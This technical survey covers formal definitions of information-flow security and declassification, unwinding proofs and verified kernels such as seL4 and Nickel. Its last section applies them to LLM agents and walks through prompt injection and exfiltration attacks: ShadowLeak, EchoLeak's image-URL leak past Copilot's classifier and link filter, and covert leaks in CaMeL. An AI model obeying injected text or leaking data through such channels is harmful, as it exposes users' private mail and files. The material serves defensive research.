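Dam's definition accepts the original program. It also compares runs step by step, but it requires only that the two marked assignments have the same effect on security levels and that the memories afterwards agree on all low variables except l. Dam requires no more than this because the policy does not specify what a released variable contains. Both definitions would allow the program to store the result of the test in h1 and then release h1. Like Rushby, Dam makes the worst-case assumption that once one high bit is released, all of them may be.

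This assumption covers only the level the release comes from. If the program tests a top-secret variable t instead of h, Dam's definition rejects it. An observer at level High can already read h1 and h2, so the assignments release nothing new to her, but the value of l would tell her about t.

Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that Dam's definition arguably has less code locality than Mantel and Sands's. Under Dam's definition, an auditor cannot find everything that the program releases by reading only the marked lines, because the tests that lead to those lines may leak information too. Dam also proved that an algorithm can decide whether a program in a simple parallel language meets his condition, provided that one can decide whether two expressions always have the same value.

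### Four principles for definitions of release

With so many competing definitions, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles as sanity checks:

- Semantic consistency: replacing a part of the program that contains no release with an equivalent part does not change whether the program is secure.
- Conservativity: a program with no release is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.
- Monotonicity of release: adding release marks to a secure program cannot make it insecure.
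- Non-occlusion: a release cannot hide other leaks.

A deliberately naive definition shows why the last principle is necessary. Under this definition, a program is secure if any two runs that start with the same public data either look the same to Low or include at least one release. The definition satisfies the first three principles, but a program that has released one harmless draft can then copy the whole mailbox to outsiders and still count as secure.

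Occlusion also occurs in delimited release, a definition that collects all the expressions the programmer has marked and lets the program reveal their values anywhere. For example, a program might always copy h × h to l without a mark, and also contain a marked release of h × h in a branch that never runs. Delimited release accepts this program because the mark in the unused branch also permits the unmarked copy.

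Mantel and Sands's condition avoids occlusion by starting afresh after each step. It also satisfies conservativity, and semantic consistency if two programs count as equivalent only when they run at the same speed. It fails monotonicity. Sabelfeld and Sands's counterexample is

if h = 42 then [l := l] else l := l

Both branches leave l unchanged, so the program is secure without the brackets. Adding them makes it insecure, because the condition requires a marked step in one run to match a marked step in the other. This amounts to assuming that an attacker can see a release happen even when it reveals nothing, so she would learn whether h is 42. Sabelfeld and Sands suggested treating a release that leaks nothing as an ordinary step, and vice versa.

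They don't consider the principles necessary for every policy, but they regard a violation as a sign of a possible vulnerability. Here the violation mostly causes false alarms. If a programmer adds an unnecessary mark as a precaution, the checker may start rejecting a safe program.

### The WHERE condition

Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, repaired the condition and called the new version WHERE. They made three changes:

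- A marked step may release information from several levels at once. This suits an assignment such as [l := h + k], where h and k have different levels.
- Each source level needs either an exception or an ordinary upward flow to the target, so a release may also mix in public data.
- A marked step in one run no longer has to match a marked step in the other.

The third change restores monotonicity. In the counterexample, [l := l] and l := l leave the same value in l, so WHERE accepts the program with or without the brackets. It still rejects the program that chooses between h1 and h2, because identical memories would give different values of l.

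Mantel and Reinhard proved that WHERE satisfies the first three principles. Monotonicity holds for the policy as well as the program, so adding an exception to ⇝ never makes a secure program insecure. They argue that nobody can prove non-occlusion formally, because the proof would need an independent definition of which leaks are acceptable, and WHERE is an attempt at such a definition. They also proved that running secure pieces one after another or in parallel threads gives a secure program, so a checker can examine a large program piece by piece.

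WHERE does not limit what a marked step releases. Suppose a policy lets the program publish the sum of two salaries, h1 + h2, and the program is

h1 := 0; [l := h1 + h2]

WHERE accepts this program, although l ends up holding the second salary. Mantel and Reinhard therefore added a separate condition, WHAT1, that lists the expressions whose initial values an observer may learn, much as a filter function limits what may pass along an arrow. Two runs that agree on the permitted expressions must still agree on them after every step. If the salaries are 3 and 4 in one run and 5 and 2 in the other, the sum is 7 in both. After h1 := 0, the sums differ (4 and 2), so WHAT1 rejects the program.

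WHAT1 is also too strict because it rejects h1 := 0 on its own, which releases nothing. Permitting the sum makes this harmless program count as insecure, so monotonicity fails again. A second version, WHAT2, restores monotonicity by letting the checker ignore permitted expressions that the program doesn't need, but combining two secure pieces may now give an insecure program. Mantel and Reinhard found that it is fundamentally difficult for conditions of this kind to have both properties. Their type system, a set of rules for checking program text automatically, enforces all three conditions.

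### Attackers who can act only at release points

The conditions so far also allow an attacker to influence what a program releases. Suppose s is secret and outsiders control u. The program [p := u × s] satisfies WHERE, but outsiders learn s if they set u to 1 and nothing if they set it to 0. An email assistant faces the same problem because outsiders write some of the text it acts on.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, include such attackers in the guarantee. Their programs contain two kinds of marked statement, "declassify" to release secret data and "endorse" to accept untrusted data as trusted. Programmers commonly audit only these statements when they look for vulnerabilities. Empirical studies suggest that this works, but Kanniwadi and Myers found no formal statement of why it should.

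They supply one by comparing two attackers, a method they take from cryptography. The real attacker can read every public variable and change every untrusted one throughout the run. The ideal attacker can act only at the marked statements, where she may supply the value that a program endorses or read the value that it declassifies. A program p is secure if for every real attacker Aᵣ there is an ideal attacker Aᵢ such that

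⟦p | Aᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦p | Aᵢ⟧

The brackets stand for everything the program outputs and the attacker reveals, for each possible input. If a public variable always holds 42, the ideal attacker doesn't need to read it, because she can produce 42 herself. If it holds a secret that no marked statement released, she can't produce it, and the program fails the definition.

Kanniwadi and Myers prove that every program their type system accepts is secure in this sense. The result holds for every attacker who can read whatever she can write, so it also covers programs whose users distrust one another. If the program contains no endorse statements, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. The type system must therefore reject [p := u × s] unless the programmer also endorses u. The endorsement shows an auditor that outsiders affect the release.

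The type system treats secret branches as Mantel and Sands do, permitting a downgrade only where the path leading to it does not depend on secrets. The underlying guarantee, however, is closer to Dam's. In the program that chooses between h1 and h2, an attacker who reads l at the marked statements learns as much as one who reads it at any other time.

An attacker may also be able to change data that she cannot read. In a sealed-bid auction, Alice's and Bob's bids might both carry a label so restrictive that neither bidder can read them. The flow rules then let Bob run "bob_bid := alice_bid + 1", and he wins by the smallest possible margin without seeing Alice's bid. Here, less restrictive labels that let each bidder read their own bid make the program more secure, because the same assignment becomes a forbidden flow from Alice to Bob.

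An older definition that excludes this attack refers to the endorse statements, so it rejects the faulty auction even if the program is changed to always return 0 and no bidder can gain anything. This resembles the false alarm over [l := l]. Kanniwadi and Myers's definition depends only on observable behavior and accepts the changed program. They checked their proofs, about 5,000 lines, in the proof assistant Rocq. Unlike the lockstep conditions, their guarantee does not cover what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes.

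### Release without weakening noninterference

All these conditions make exceptions to noninterference. Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, argue that exceptions are unnecessary. In their language, the type of a value lists the data it depends on, so the result of checking a password has a type marked "secret". A type can also list data that a computation must not depend on. For example, a programmer can declare that a neural network must never run on untrusted input. The type checker then lets the program pass a stored password to the network, and labels the result secret, but reports an error if the program passes the network text from a user.

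A useful password checker has to reveal whether the entered password is correct. Gouni and colleagues' language allows this by letting a piece of code hide its dependencies behind an abstract name, such as α. Outside that code, it is visible that the answer depends on α but not that α stands for the password's label. Programmers already use the same technique to hide how a module stores its data. Release therefore needs no special instruction. Gouni and colleagues prove full noninterference for the language and give a version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

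Their account also simplifies protection against attackers who influence a release. The older definition that covers the auction compares four runs of a program, whereas theirs compares two, as ordinary noninterference does. An auditor still has to decide whether the released values are safe to reveal, but finds them by looking for places where code hides a secret label instead of looking for brackets.

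## Proving that a system has no other way out

The definitions of security compare whole histories, and even a small machine has infinitely many. Engineers therefore prove security by unwinding, which replaces the condition on histories with conditions on single steps. Goguen and Meseguer introduced unwinding for multilevel policies in 1984, and Rushby adapted it to intransitive policies in his 1992 report.

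### Rushby's three conditions

For each domain u, the engineer first decides which states look alike to u. The notation s ~ᵤ t means that states s and t do. Usually this means that the parts of memory u can see have the same contents in both states, but any equivalence relation will do. The relations must satisfy three conditions for all states s and t, every domain u and every action a:

- Output consistency: if s ~ᵤ t, then obs(s, u) = obs(t, u).
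- Weak step consistency: if s ~ᵤ t and s ~ᵥ t, where v is dom(a), then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a).
- Local respect: if dom(a) may not influence u directly, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a).

Output consistency ensures that a domain u observes the same thing in states that count as alike for u. Under weak step consistency, what u sees after an action depends only on what u and the acting domain could see before it. Local respect means that an action changes nothing visible to u unless the policy has an arrow from the acting domain to u.

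Rushby proved that a machine is IP-secure if such relations exist. The proof compares the run of a history with the run of its intransitive purge for u, step by step from the initial state, and shows that at every point the two states look alike to all the sources for the remaining actions.

1. If the purge keeps the next action, both runs perform it. Its domain is one of the sources, so the states looked alike to that domain beforehand. Weak step consistency then keeps them alike for every remaining source the domain may influence, and local respect does so for the others.
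2. If the purge deletes the next action, only the full run performs it. Its domain may not influence any remaining source, so local respect keeps the states alike.
3. After the last action, the only source is u. The states look alike to u, and output consistency gives the same observation.

The older theorem for transitive policies uses ordinary step consistency, which requires the same result even if the two states looked different to the acting domain. This requirement is easy to meet in a multilevel system, because an engineer can always let a domain see everything that the domains below it see. It is harder for a gate to meet, because what outsiders receive depends on a draft they have not seen.

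### The register example

Rushby illustrates the theorem with a machine that has four domains, U, V, W and X, and three registers, u, v and x, which all start at 0. The policy is U → W, V → W and W → X. U's action sets u to 1, V's action sets v to 2, and W's action sets x to the sum of u and v. X outputs the contents of x. In an insecure variant, X outputs u + v directly.

| History | u | v | x | X sees in the secure machine | X sees in the variant |
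|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U V | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| U V W | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the intransitive purge for X deletes U's action because W has not acted yet. X should therefore see 0, as it does after the empty history, but in the variant it sees 1.

For the unwinding proof, let U see u, V see v, W see both u and v, and X see x. The secure machine meets all three conditions:

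- X's output depends only on x, which X sees.
- U's action changes only u, which U and W see, and the policy permits U to influence W. The same goes for V's action and register v. W's action changes only x, which X sees, and the policy permits that too.
- If two states have the same u, v and x, they have the same x after W acts.

In the variant, X's output depends on u and v, so by output consistency, X's view must include at least their sum. There is no arrow from U to X, but U's action changes that sum, so local respect fails.

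Haigh and Young's theorem keeps ordinary step consistency, which fails even in the secure machine if X's view contains only x. Two states can have the same x but different values of u, and then differ in x after W acts. To satisfy the condition, the engineer must add u and v to X's view. But then U's action changes X's view in the secure machine just as it does in the variant.

Only Haigh and Young's replacement for local respect could still separate the two machines. It applies to "purgeable" actions, but whether the purge deletes an action depends on what happens later, which the condition doesn't mention. Rushby found no satisfactory reading of the condition, and thought the theorem was probably either false or limited to very few systems and policies. He also remarked that a simple type check by computer would have exposed the mismatch between how Haigh and Young defined "purgeable" and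 how they used it.

### Checking a table of access rights

Finding suitable relations takes ingenuity, but for many systems a table of access rights supplies them. Suppose that memory consists of named locations, and that the table lists which locations each domain may read and which it may write. Rushby proved that the system is secure if

whenever u may write a location that v may read, the policy contains u → v.

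This is how one reads the arrows off the type enforcement table for the printer labeler. The proof also needs three facts about the system, which Rushby calls the reference monitor assumptions. A reference monitor is the mechanism that enforces the table.

- What a domain observes depends only on locations it may read.
- If an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that the acting domain may read.
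- An action changes a location only if the acting domain may write it.

The second assumption covers only locations that the action changes. Without that limit, harmless actions would violate it. For example, when Model writes a draft, an unrelated location that Model can't read may hold 5 in one state and 7 in another, and those values will still differ after the action.

Suppose the mail server numbers outgoing messages with a counter that also advances whenever Model saves a draft, so outsiders see its value on the next message. If the table lists the counter, it shows that Model may write a location that Outside may read, so the policy would need Model → Outside. If the engineer left the counter out, the table would pass, but the system would violate the first assumption because Outside observes something it has no right to read. The engineer therefore has to check the assumptions against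 the real system, including its libraries and shared services.

The transitive version of the theorem also requires that if u → v, then v may read everything u may read. With Mailbox → Model → Gate → Outside, this would let outsiders read the mailbox. Weak step consistency makes this requirement unnecessary.

### How well the conditions fit

Rushby's conditions are sufficient for IP-security but not necessary. Van der Meyden showed that any system meeting them is also TA-secure. The public register that reveals the order of two offices' records is IP-secure but not TA-secure, so no choice of relations can satisfy the conditions for it.

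A machine is TA-secure exactly when suitable relations exist on a version of it whose states also record the complete history so far. Eggert and colleagues call this version the machine's unfolding. It behaves just like the original, but for some TA-secure machines the relations exist only on the unfolding. An engineer who cannot find them on the original may therefore have to add a record of past actions to the model before concluding that the system leaks.

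Unfolding turns a finite machine into an infinite one, so it does not give an algorithm. Eggert and colleagues found other conditions that fit exactly on the original machine. Their test for IP-security takes an observer u and a domain v that may not influence u directly:

1. Take any state the machine can reach, and the state that follows when v acts.
2. Run the same further actions from both, using only actions by domains that v may not influence.
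3. Check that u observes the same thing in both runs at every point.

The machine is IP-secure exactly when every such test succeeds. The test can leave out the domains that v may influence because any violation can be shortened to one in which none of them acts. TA-security needs a second test, which compares the two orders of a pair of actions under conditions like those for swappable actions.

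### What an algorithm can decide

These tests lead to practical algorithms for finite machines. Such an algorithm groups states that must look alike to the observer, starting with the states before and after a forbidden influence, and merges groups as further actions require. If two states in the same group give different observations, the machine is insecure, and the algorithm returns two histories that demonstrate the leak. For the variant of the register machine, it could return "U" and the empty history.

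Eggert and colleagues proved that the running time is polynomial for P-, IP- and TA-security. Apart from a factor that is constant for practical purposes, it grows as follows with the numbers of domains (D), actions (A) and states (S):

| Guarantee | Growth | With 4 domains, 10 actions and a million states |
|---|---|---|
| P-security | D × A × S | 40 million |
| IP-security | D² × A × S | 160 million |
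| TA-security | D³ × A × S | 640 million |
| TO- and ITO-security | no algorithm exists | – |

An earlier procedure for IP-security, by Hadj-Alouane and others, had a bound of 2 to the power S × 2ᴰ for S states and D domains. With ten states and four domains, that is 2¹⁶⁰. Pinsky had earlier claimed a polynomial method, but Eggert and colleagues found it incorrect because the relation it builds may violate output consistency.

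The number of states is still a serious obstacle because it doubles with each added bit of memory. Twenty bits give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. A verifier can run the algorithm on a small model of the gate's control logic, but not on a whole mail server. For larger systems, engineers have to prove the step conditions mathematically, which also works when the number of states is infinite.

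TO- and ITO-security are undecidable even for finite machines and a fixed policy with four domains, because a domain's view is a record of everything it has observed, and this record can grow without limit. The proof for TO-security uses a kind of puzzle called the Post correspondence problem. Each puzzle consists of two numbered lists of words, and it has a solution if some sequence of numbers spells the same text from both lists. With the lists "a, bc" and "ab, c", for example, the sequence 1, 2 spells "abc" from both. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists.

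Eggert and colleagues turn each puzzle into a machine. One domain secretly chooses a list and guesses numbers, while another types letters. A third sees the correctly guessed numbers. At the end, a fourth learns which list the first one chose. If the puzzle has no solution, the letters and numbers already determine the list, so the fourth domain learns nothing new. If it has a solution, the same letters and numbers fit both lists, and the fourth domain learns something that no domain allowed to inform it has observed. An algorithm that decides TO-security would therefore also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

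A tool that checks systems for TO-security must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. A verifier can still prove that a particular system is TO-secure. Rushby's conditions are enough for this proof if two states count as alike to a domain exactly when the domain observes the same thing in both. Each new observation then depends only on the action and on what the observer and the acting domain had already observed.

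### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof for a real system concerns seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access). Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code can prevent information from flowing between groups of programs, called partitions, except where a policy, which may be intransitive, permits it.

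They proved a version of nonleakage, a condition introduced by von Oheimb. Noninterference compares two histories that start from the same state. Nonleakage compares two states and runs the same history α from both:

if s ~ᵥ t for every domain v in sources(α, u), then s · α ~ᵤ t · α.

If two states differ only in places from which α gives no permitted route to u, then u can't tell them apart after α runs. Nonleakage protects the contents of other domains but doesn't hide that they acted. For the email assistant, it would hide what a medical report contains but not that Model had read a document.

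This suits seL4 because its partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, so everyone may know which partition ran and for how long. Murray and colleagues gave the scheduler an arrow to every partition, since it decides when each one runs, but gave no partition an arrow back. If every partition had one, any two could communicate through the scheduler without violating the policy.

The team proved a single-step condition equivalent to nonleakage. After any step, the state visible to a partition may depend only on what was visible to it before, on the scheduler, and, if the policy permits that flow, on the running partition. They proved this for a simpler description of the kernel, because an earlier proof had shown that it covers everything the C code can do. The new work took about 51 person-months, compared with about 25 person-years for the earlier proof.

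Several leaks came to light on the way:

- The kernel deletes an object when someone deletes the last access right to it. By deleting its own right, a partition could have found out whether another partition still held one. The team now assumes that an inactive part of the system keeps a spare copy of every right that crosses a boundary, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.
- The kernel didn't isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's. The proof assumes that all interrupts except the timer's are off, so programs have to keep checking their devices for news.
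- In some cases, the kernel made choices visible to programs by consulting memory that the simpler description left out. The team added the missing detail and repaired the earlier proofs.

The team already knew that the original scheduler did not isolate partitions, and replaced it. Apart from that, the C code needed only one minor change, made to simplify verification. Messages between partitions were among the hardest parts of the proof. The team had to show that sending a message reveals nothing to the sender about who is waiting to receive.

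The proof does not cover precise timing. A partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends, and shared caches can reveal what another partition did. Murray and colleagues thought that engineers could reduce timing channels on modern commodity hardware but not eliminate them. They also assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and 450 lines of assembly code were correct, that the initial setup matched the policy, and that devices could not write to memory directly.

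Klein, Andronick and colleagues report two further results that narrow these gaps. A proof that the kernel's compiled binary correctly implements the C code removes the need to trust the compiler. An upper limit on the kernel's execution time would let engineers refuse system calls near the end of a turn, though this would not stop leaks through caches.

### Nickel and automatic proofs

The seL4 team wrote 27,756 lines of proof for information flow alone. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) automated much of this kind of work. A developer gives Nickel a policy and a description of a system's operations. Nickel passes the step conditions to Z3, a program that searches for values that violate a logical formula, and gets back either a proof or an example of a leak. Nickel then checks that the code preserves the guarantee.

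Nickel proves a version of noninterference based on the intransitive purge, so it also covers whether an action happened at all. Many of the leaks it targets come from shared resources. For example, in a system with N pages of memory, one program can take N − 1 of them, then take the last page to signal a 1 or leave it to signal a 0. Another program then asks for a page and learns the bit from whether it gets one. Error messages can leak information in the same way if they distinguish a free page from one that another program is using.

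The team built NiStar, an operating-system kernel in which users own labels that restrict their data and can choose to release it. Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues later explained in *A note on verifying information flow control systems with Nickel* (2019) why a transitive policy was not enough. The workaround they used with a transitive policy caught many leaks but missed a faulty operation that let Alice release another user's data. With the intransitive policy, Nickel catches this mistake and still lets Alice release her own data.

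NiStar was inspired by an older kernel, HiStar, which had a leak in how programs freed objects. NiStar closes the leak by requiring write access to both an object and its container to free the object. As a side effect, users can create "zombie" objects that nobody can remove.

Nickel also reproduced three known covert channels in ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft software. Nickel's guarantees do not cover timing, sound or energy use, or systems that run operations at the same time. Its developers considered TA-security but kept the simpler definition, which they found sufficient for their systems.

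A proof of this kind depends heavily on its policy. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues first gave another of their kernels, NiKOS, a policy that allowed flows from every process to the scheduler and back. They point out that two processes could then communicate through the scheduler, and the proof would still succeed. They wrote a second policy that, like the one for seL4, allows no flows into the scheduler.

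Verified systems also differ in what has been proved about them. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared eleven of them in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* and found four kinds of specification. One of them, Komodo, isolates protected programs called enclaves from the operating system. Its proof relies on output consistency and ordinary step consistency, but not local respect. These conditions allow the operating system to overwrite an enclave's memory with zeros, because two states that looked alike to the enclave before the overwrite still look alike afterwards. Local respect would forbid the overwrite because it changes the enclave's memory.

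Nelson and colleagues also found three ways to handle deliberate release. Some teams verify the releasing component separately and prove noninterference only for the rest. Others keep a transitive policy but exempt particular operations, which someone then has to audit. NiStar and seL4 use an intransitive policy, which makes the release explicit but can be harder to design and understand.

### When the machine is nondeterministic

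A design that leaves choices open can undermine a proof. Suppose the design for the email assistant lets Gate answer with any of its 16 fixed replies. A program that picks the reply based on the first word of a secret document would fit the design but leak information about the document.

For this reason, Murray and colleagues allow no nondeterminism that programs can observe. Removing it from their description of seL4 took about 23 of the 51 person-months. Choices that programs cannot observe, such as how the kernel numbers address spaces internally, could remain nondeterministic.

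Interrupts are unpredictable too, so the team modeled them as an endless list of events, fixed in advance but unknown, and proved the result for every possible list. The email assistant's domain Random, which supplies the language model's random choices, plays a similar role. If the machine itself is still nondeterministic, the engineer needs one of the definitions for such machines, such as the extensions of TA-security by Engelhardt and colleagues. Eggert and colleagues left open the complexity of checking these definitions.

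### When permissions change during a run

The theorem about access tables assumes that the table never changes. Rushby notes that Bell and La Padula's model includes operations that change access rights, and that two of the operations they proposed for the Multics operating system permit insecure flows. Their model restricts flows through ordinary data but does not account for information carried by the table itself. Rushby recommends checking each operation that changes the table directly against the unwinding conditions.

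A change of permission can itself reveal information. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues describe a system that marks a clean program as tainted whenever a tainted program sends it data. This is meant to prevent a program from receiving tainted information and staying clean. But a clean program can start a clean helper, and a tainted program can then send the helper a message to signal a 1, or send nothing to signal a 0. The helper reports to the clean program only if the helper is still clean, so when no report arrives, the clean program can infer a 1 without becoming tainted.

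Even an authorized change can break the step conditions. In SFSCQ, a verified file system, Alice may transfer a file to Bob. Two states that differ only in the contents of her file look alike to Bob before the transfer but not afterwards, which violates ordinary step consistency. Nelson and colleagues explain that SFSCQ's developers made an exception for this operation. Weak step consistency needs no exception, because the two states already looked different to Alice, who performed the action.

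In many systems, the domain that performs an action depends on which program is running. Nickel therefore lets dom depend on the state as well as the action, and adds two conditions. If two states look alike to the acting domain, the action must belong to the same domain in both. If they look alike to some observer, the policy must allow the acting domain to influence that observer in both states or in neither. Nickel does not support policies whose arrows change with the state, although Eggert and colleagues note that exact unwinding conditions exist for systems with such policies.

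The seL4 proof avoids the problem by keeping channels between partitions fixed after startup. Even closing a one-way channel would be visible to both sides, so it would send information backwards.

### When a component is split into parts

Suppose engineers prove the email assistant secure with Gate as one domain, then divide Gate into a sanitizer and a reviewer. The old proof does not show that the system satisfies the new policy, Model → Sanitizer → Reviewer → Outside. Van der Meyden's theorem on architectural refinement lets them carry a proof from a detailed policy to a coarser one, but not the other way.

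A coarse domain can also hide a leak. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, who developed Nickel, followed earlier work on ARINC 653 and modeled all message transmission as one domain. They say that this policy cannot catch leaks caused by mixing data from different ports, and that a better one would split the transmitter among the ports.

With an access table, engineers can limit the new work. The checks between Mailbox, Model and Outside stay valid if their access rights do not change. For each location that Gate could read or write, the engineers have to decide which rights Sanitizer and Reviewer need. If both may write to the outgoing mail queue, the check fails, because Outside reads from the queue and the new policy has no arrow from Sanitizer to Outside. They also have to establish the reference monitor assumptions for each part separately. For instance, if the two parts share memory in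 one process, Sanitizer might use a variable that only Reviewer may read.

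## Building the policy into an LLM agent

The email policy, Outside → Mailbox → Model → Gate → Outside, has to hold even when Model misbehaves. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow these instructions as if its owner had written them. The policy allows this because it lets Outside influence Model through Mailbox. It only limits what can get out afterwards, so the engineer must assume that Model will use any exit it can reach.

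### The paths from Model to Outside

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs when the model asks for them. Many tools send information out even though nobody thinks of them as ways to send messages. Each such path adds an edge to the drawing:

| Path | Edge it adds | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | Model → Outside | Only Gate may run tools whose effects outsiders can see |
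| Fetched web addresses | Model → Outside | Gate makes every web request, or the agent has no web access |
| Links and images shown to the owner | Model → Screen → Outside | The screen shows plain text only, or Gate checks each answer first |
| Error messages | Model → Outside if outsiders receive them, Gate → Model if Model does | Errors go only to the owner |
| Shared memory and logs | Model → Memory → Outside | Nobody with an exit that avoids Gate may read them |
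| Number, order and timing of calls | Model → Outside | A fixed schedule of calls, though some signal usually remains |

Gate has to check each tool argument separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) compares two calls that send a message. In the harmless one, the owner chose the recipient and the text comes from an outside source. In the attack, outside text determines the recipient too. If a single rule covers the whole call, allowing outside influence lets the attack through, and forbidding it blocks the harmless message.

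A web address can contain data after the server's name, so a request to read a page can also send text to the server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive mail and visit an address that contained it. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's own computers, so a company that monitored only its employees' machines could have missed it.

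The original drawing omits the owner's screen, which can also leak data. The agent's answer may contain an image or link with private data in its address. Many programs request the image as soon as they display the answer, which sends that address to an outside server, and clicking a link does the same. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon closed one such leak in its Q assistant by no longer rendering links. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same recipient check to the agent's answers to its own user as to any other message.

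Error messages can leak information more subtly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that a refused action stays in the agent's history and can shape what the agent does next. If a refusal reveals that a certain file exists, a later draft may depend on that fact, and Gate would detect nothing unusual in the draft. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, silently deletes old untrusted entries when their store is full, because an error message would reveal how full the store was.

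Agents that work in teams also write a lot to places that outgoing checks don't cover. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, searched 4,979 runs with five older models, including GPT-4o, for private data that the task did not require. They found leak rates of 27.2% for final answers, 46.7% for shared memory and 68.8% for messages between agents. An audit of final answers alone would have missed 41.7% of the violations. These figures measure exposure inside the system, and the data reaches Outside only if someone there can read the memory or the messages. Tests of defenses often leave out internal channels. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests four of AgentLeak's seven channels and omits shared memory, logs and saved files.

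Finally, Model can signal through the timing of a call, or through whether it makes one at all. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, collects outgoing requests into fixed time windows, pads them to fixed sizes and limits their rate. Its stated aim is to make these channels narrow enough to monitor, because nobody can eliminate them completely.

### EchoLeak

The best-known leak around an agent's checks went through the owner's screen. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

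1. An outsider sent the user an email with hidden instructions.
2. The user later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained some of that material.
4. The user's program fetched the image automatically, which delivered the address to the attacker's server.

The user did not have to click anything. Copilot had a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of servers the program could load images from. The email's wording got past the classifier, and the filter missed one way of writing links. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. In the drawing's terms, the list was written as if the path ended at this service, but the service had an arrow to Outside.

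Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 but found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Even perfect review of outgoing email would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot never sent an email.

### CaMeL

Several agent designs try to close these paths by recording where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one of the first, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts:

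- A planner, which is a language model that sees only the owner's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- An interpreter runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
- A reader, which is a second language model without tools, handles untrusted text. For example, it can extract a client's name from an email and return it to the interpreter.
- Policy functions decide whether each tool call may proceed. They use the interpreter's records of where every value came from and who may read it.

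An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change a value, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL permits release wherever a policy function allows it. For the email assistant, a function might allow a reply only if the recipient may already read everything the text depends on. The interpreter and the policy functions together then act as Gate.

CaMeL came without a proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies two leaks in it. The first comes from code that a program does not run. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if the owner's bank balance is above some threshold, but the following version gets through:

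1. Set two variables, tmp and rich, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to false.
3. If tmp is still true, set rich to false.
4. If rich is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, step 2 marks tmp as secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so rich keeps its public label and the email goes out. When the balance is low, step 3 sets rich to false and no email goes out. Either way, the recipient learns whether the balance is high.

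The second leak involves CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop does not track this dependence. Each attempt reveals only one bit, but a program that keeps retrying can leak a whole secret.

Attackers can also exploit branches that the planner deliberately wrote into the program, because a planted value may determine which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen and finds that fake cookie banners can steer them this way. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds limits on what each branch may do. The resulting agent kept 97% of the CaMeL version's usefulness and blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

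Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of these attacks at comparable task performance. Later reruns confirmed the security result but found a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* suggest that the policy functions cause much of the drop. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the functions switched off and 18 with them on.

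### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft that lets the planner keep making decisions while the task runs. Every message and tool result has a label that records whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrustworthy if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

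Adding a tool result with a more restrictive label than the conversation's would restrict everything the agent did afterwards. FIDES therefore stores such results in variables and shows the planner only the variable names. To get information about a hidden email, the planner can query a separate model that has no tools, and can limit the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that no untrusted data influenced a consequential action and that all recipients are allowed to read the data they receive.

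In FIDES, the fixed forms are the release points. A policy may allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text, because the answer carries at most one bit. But that bit can reveal the whole secret, as the merger example showed.

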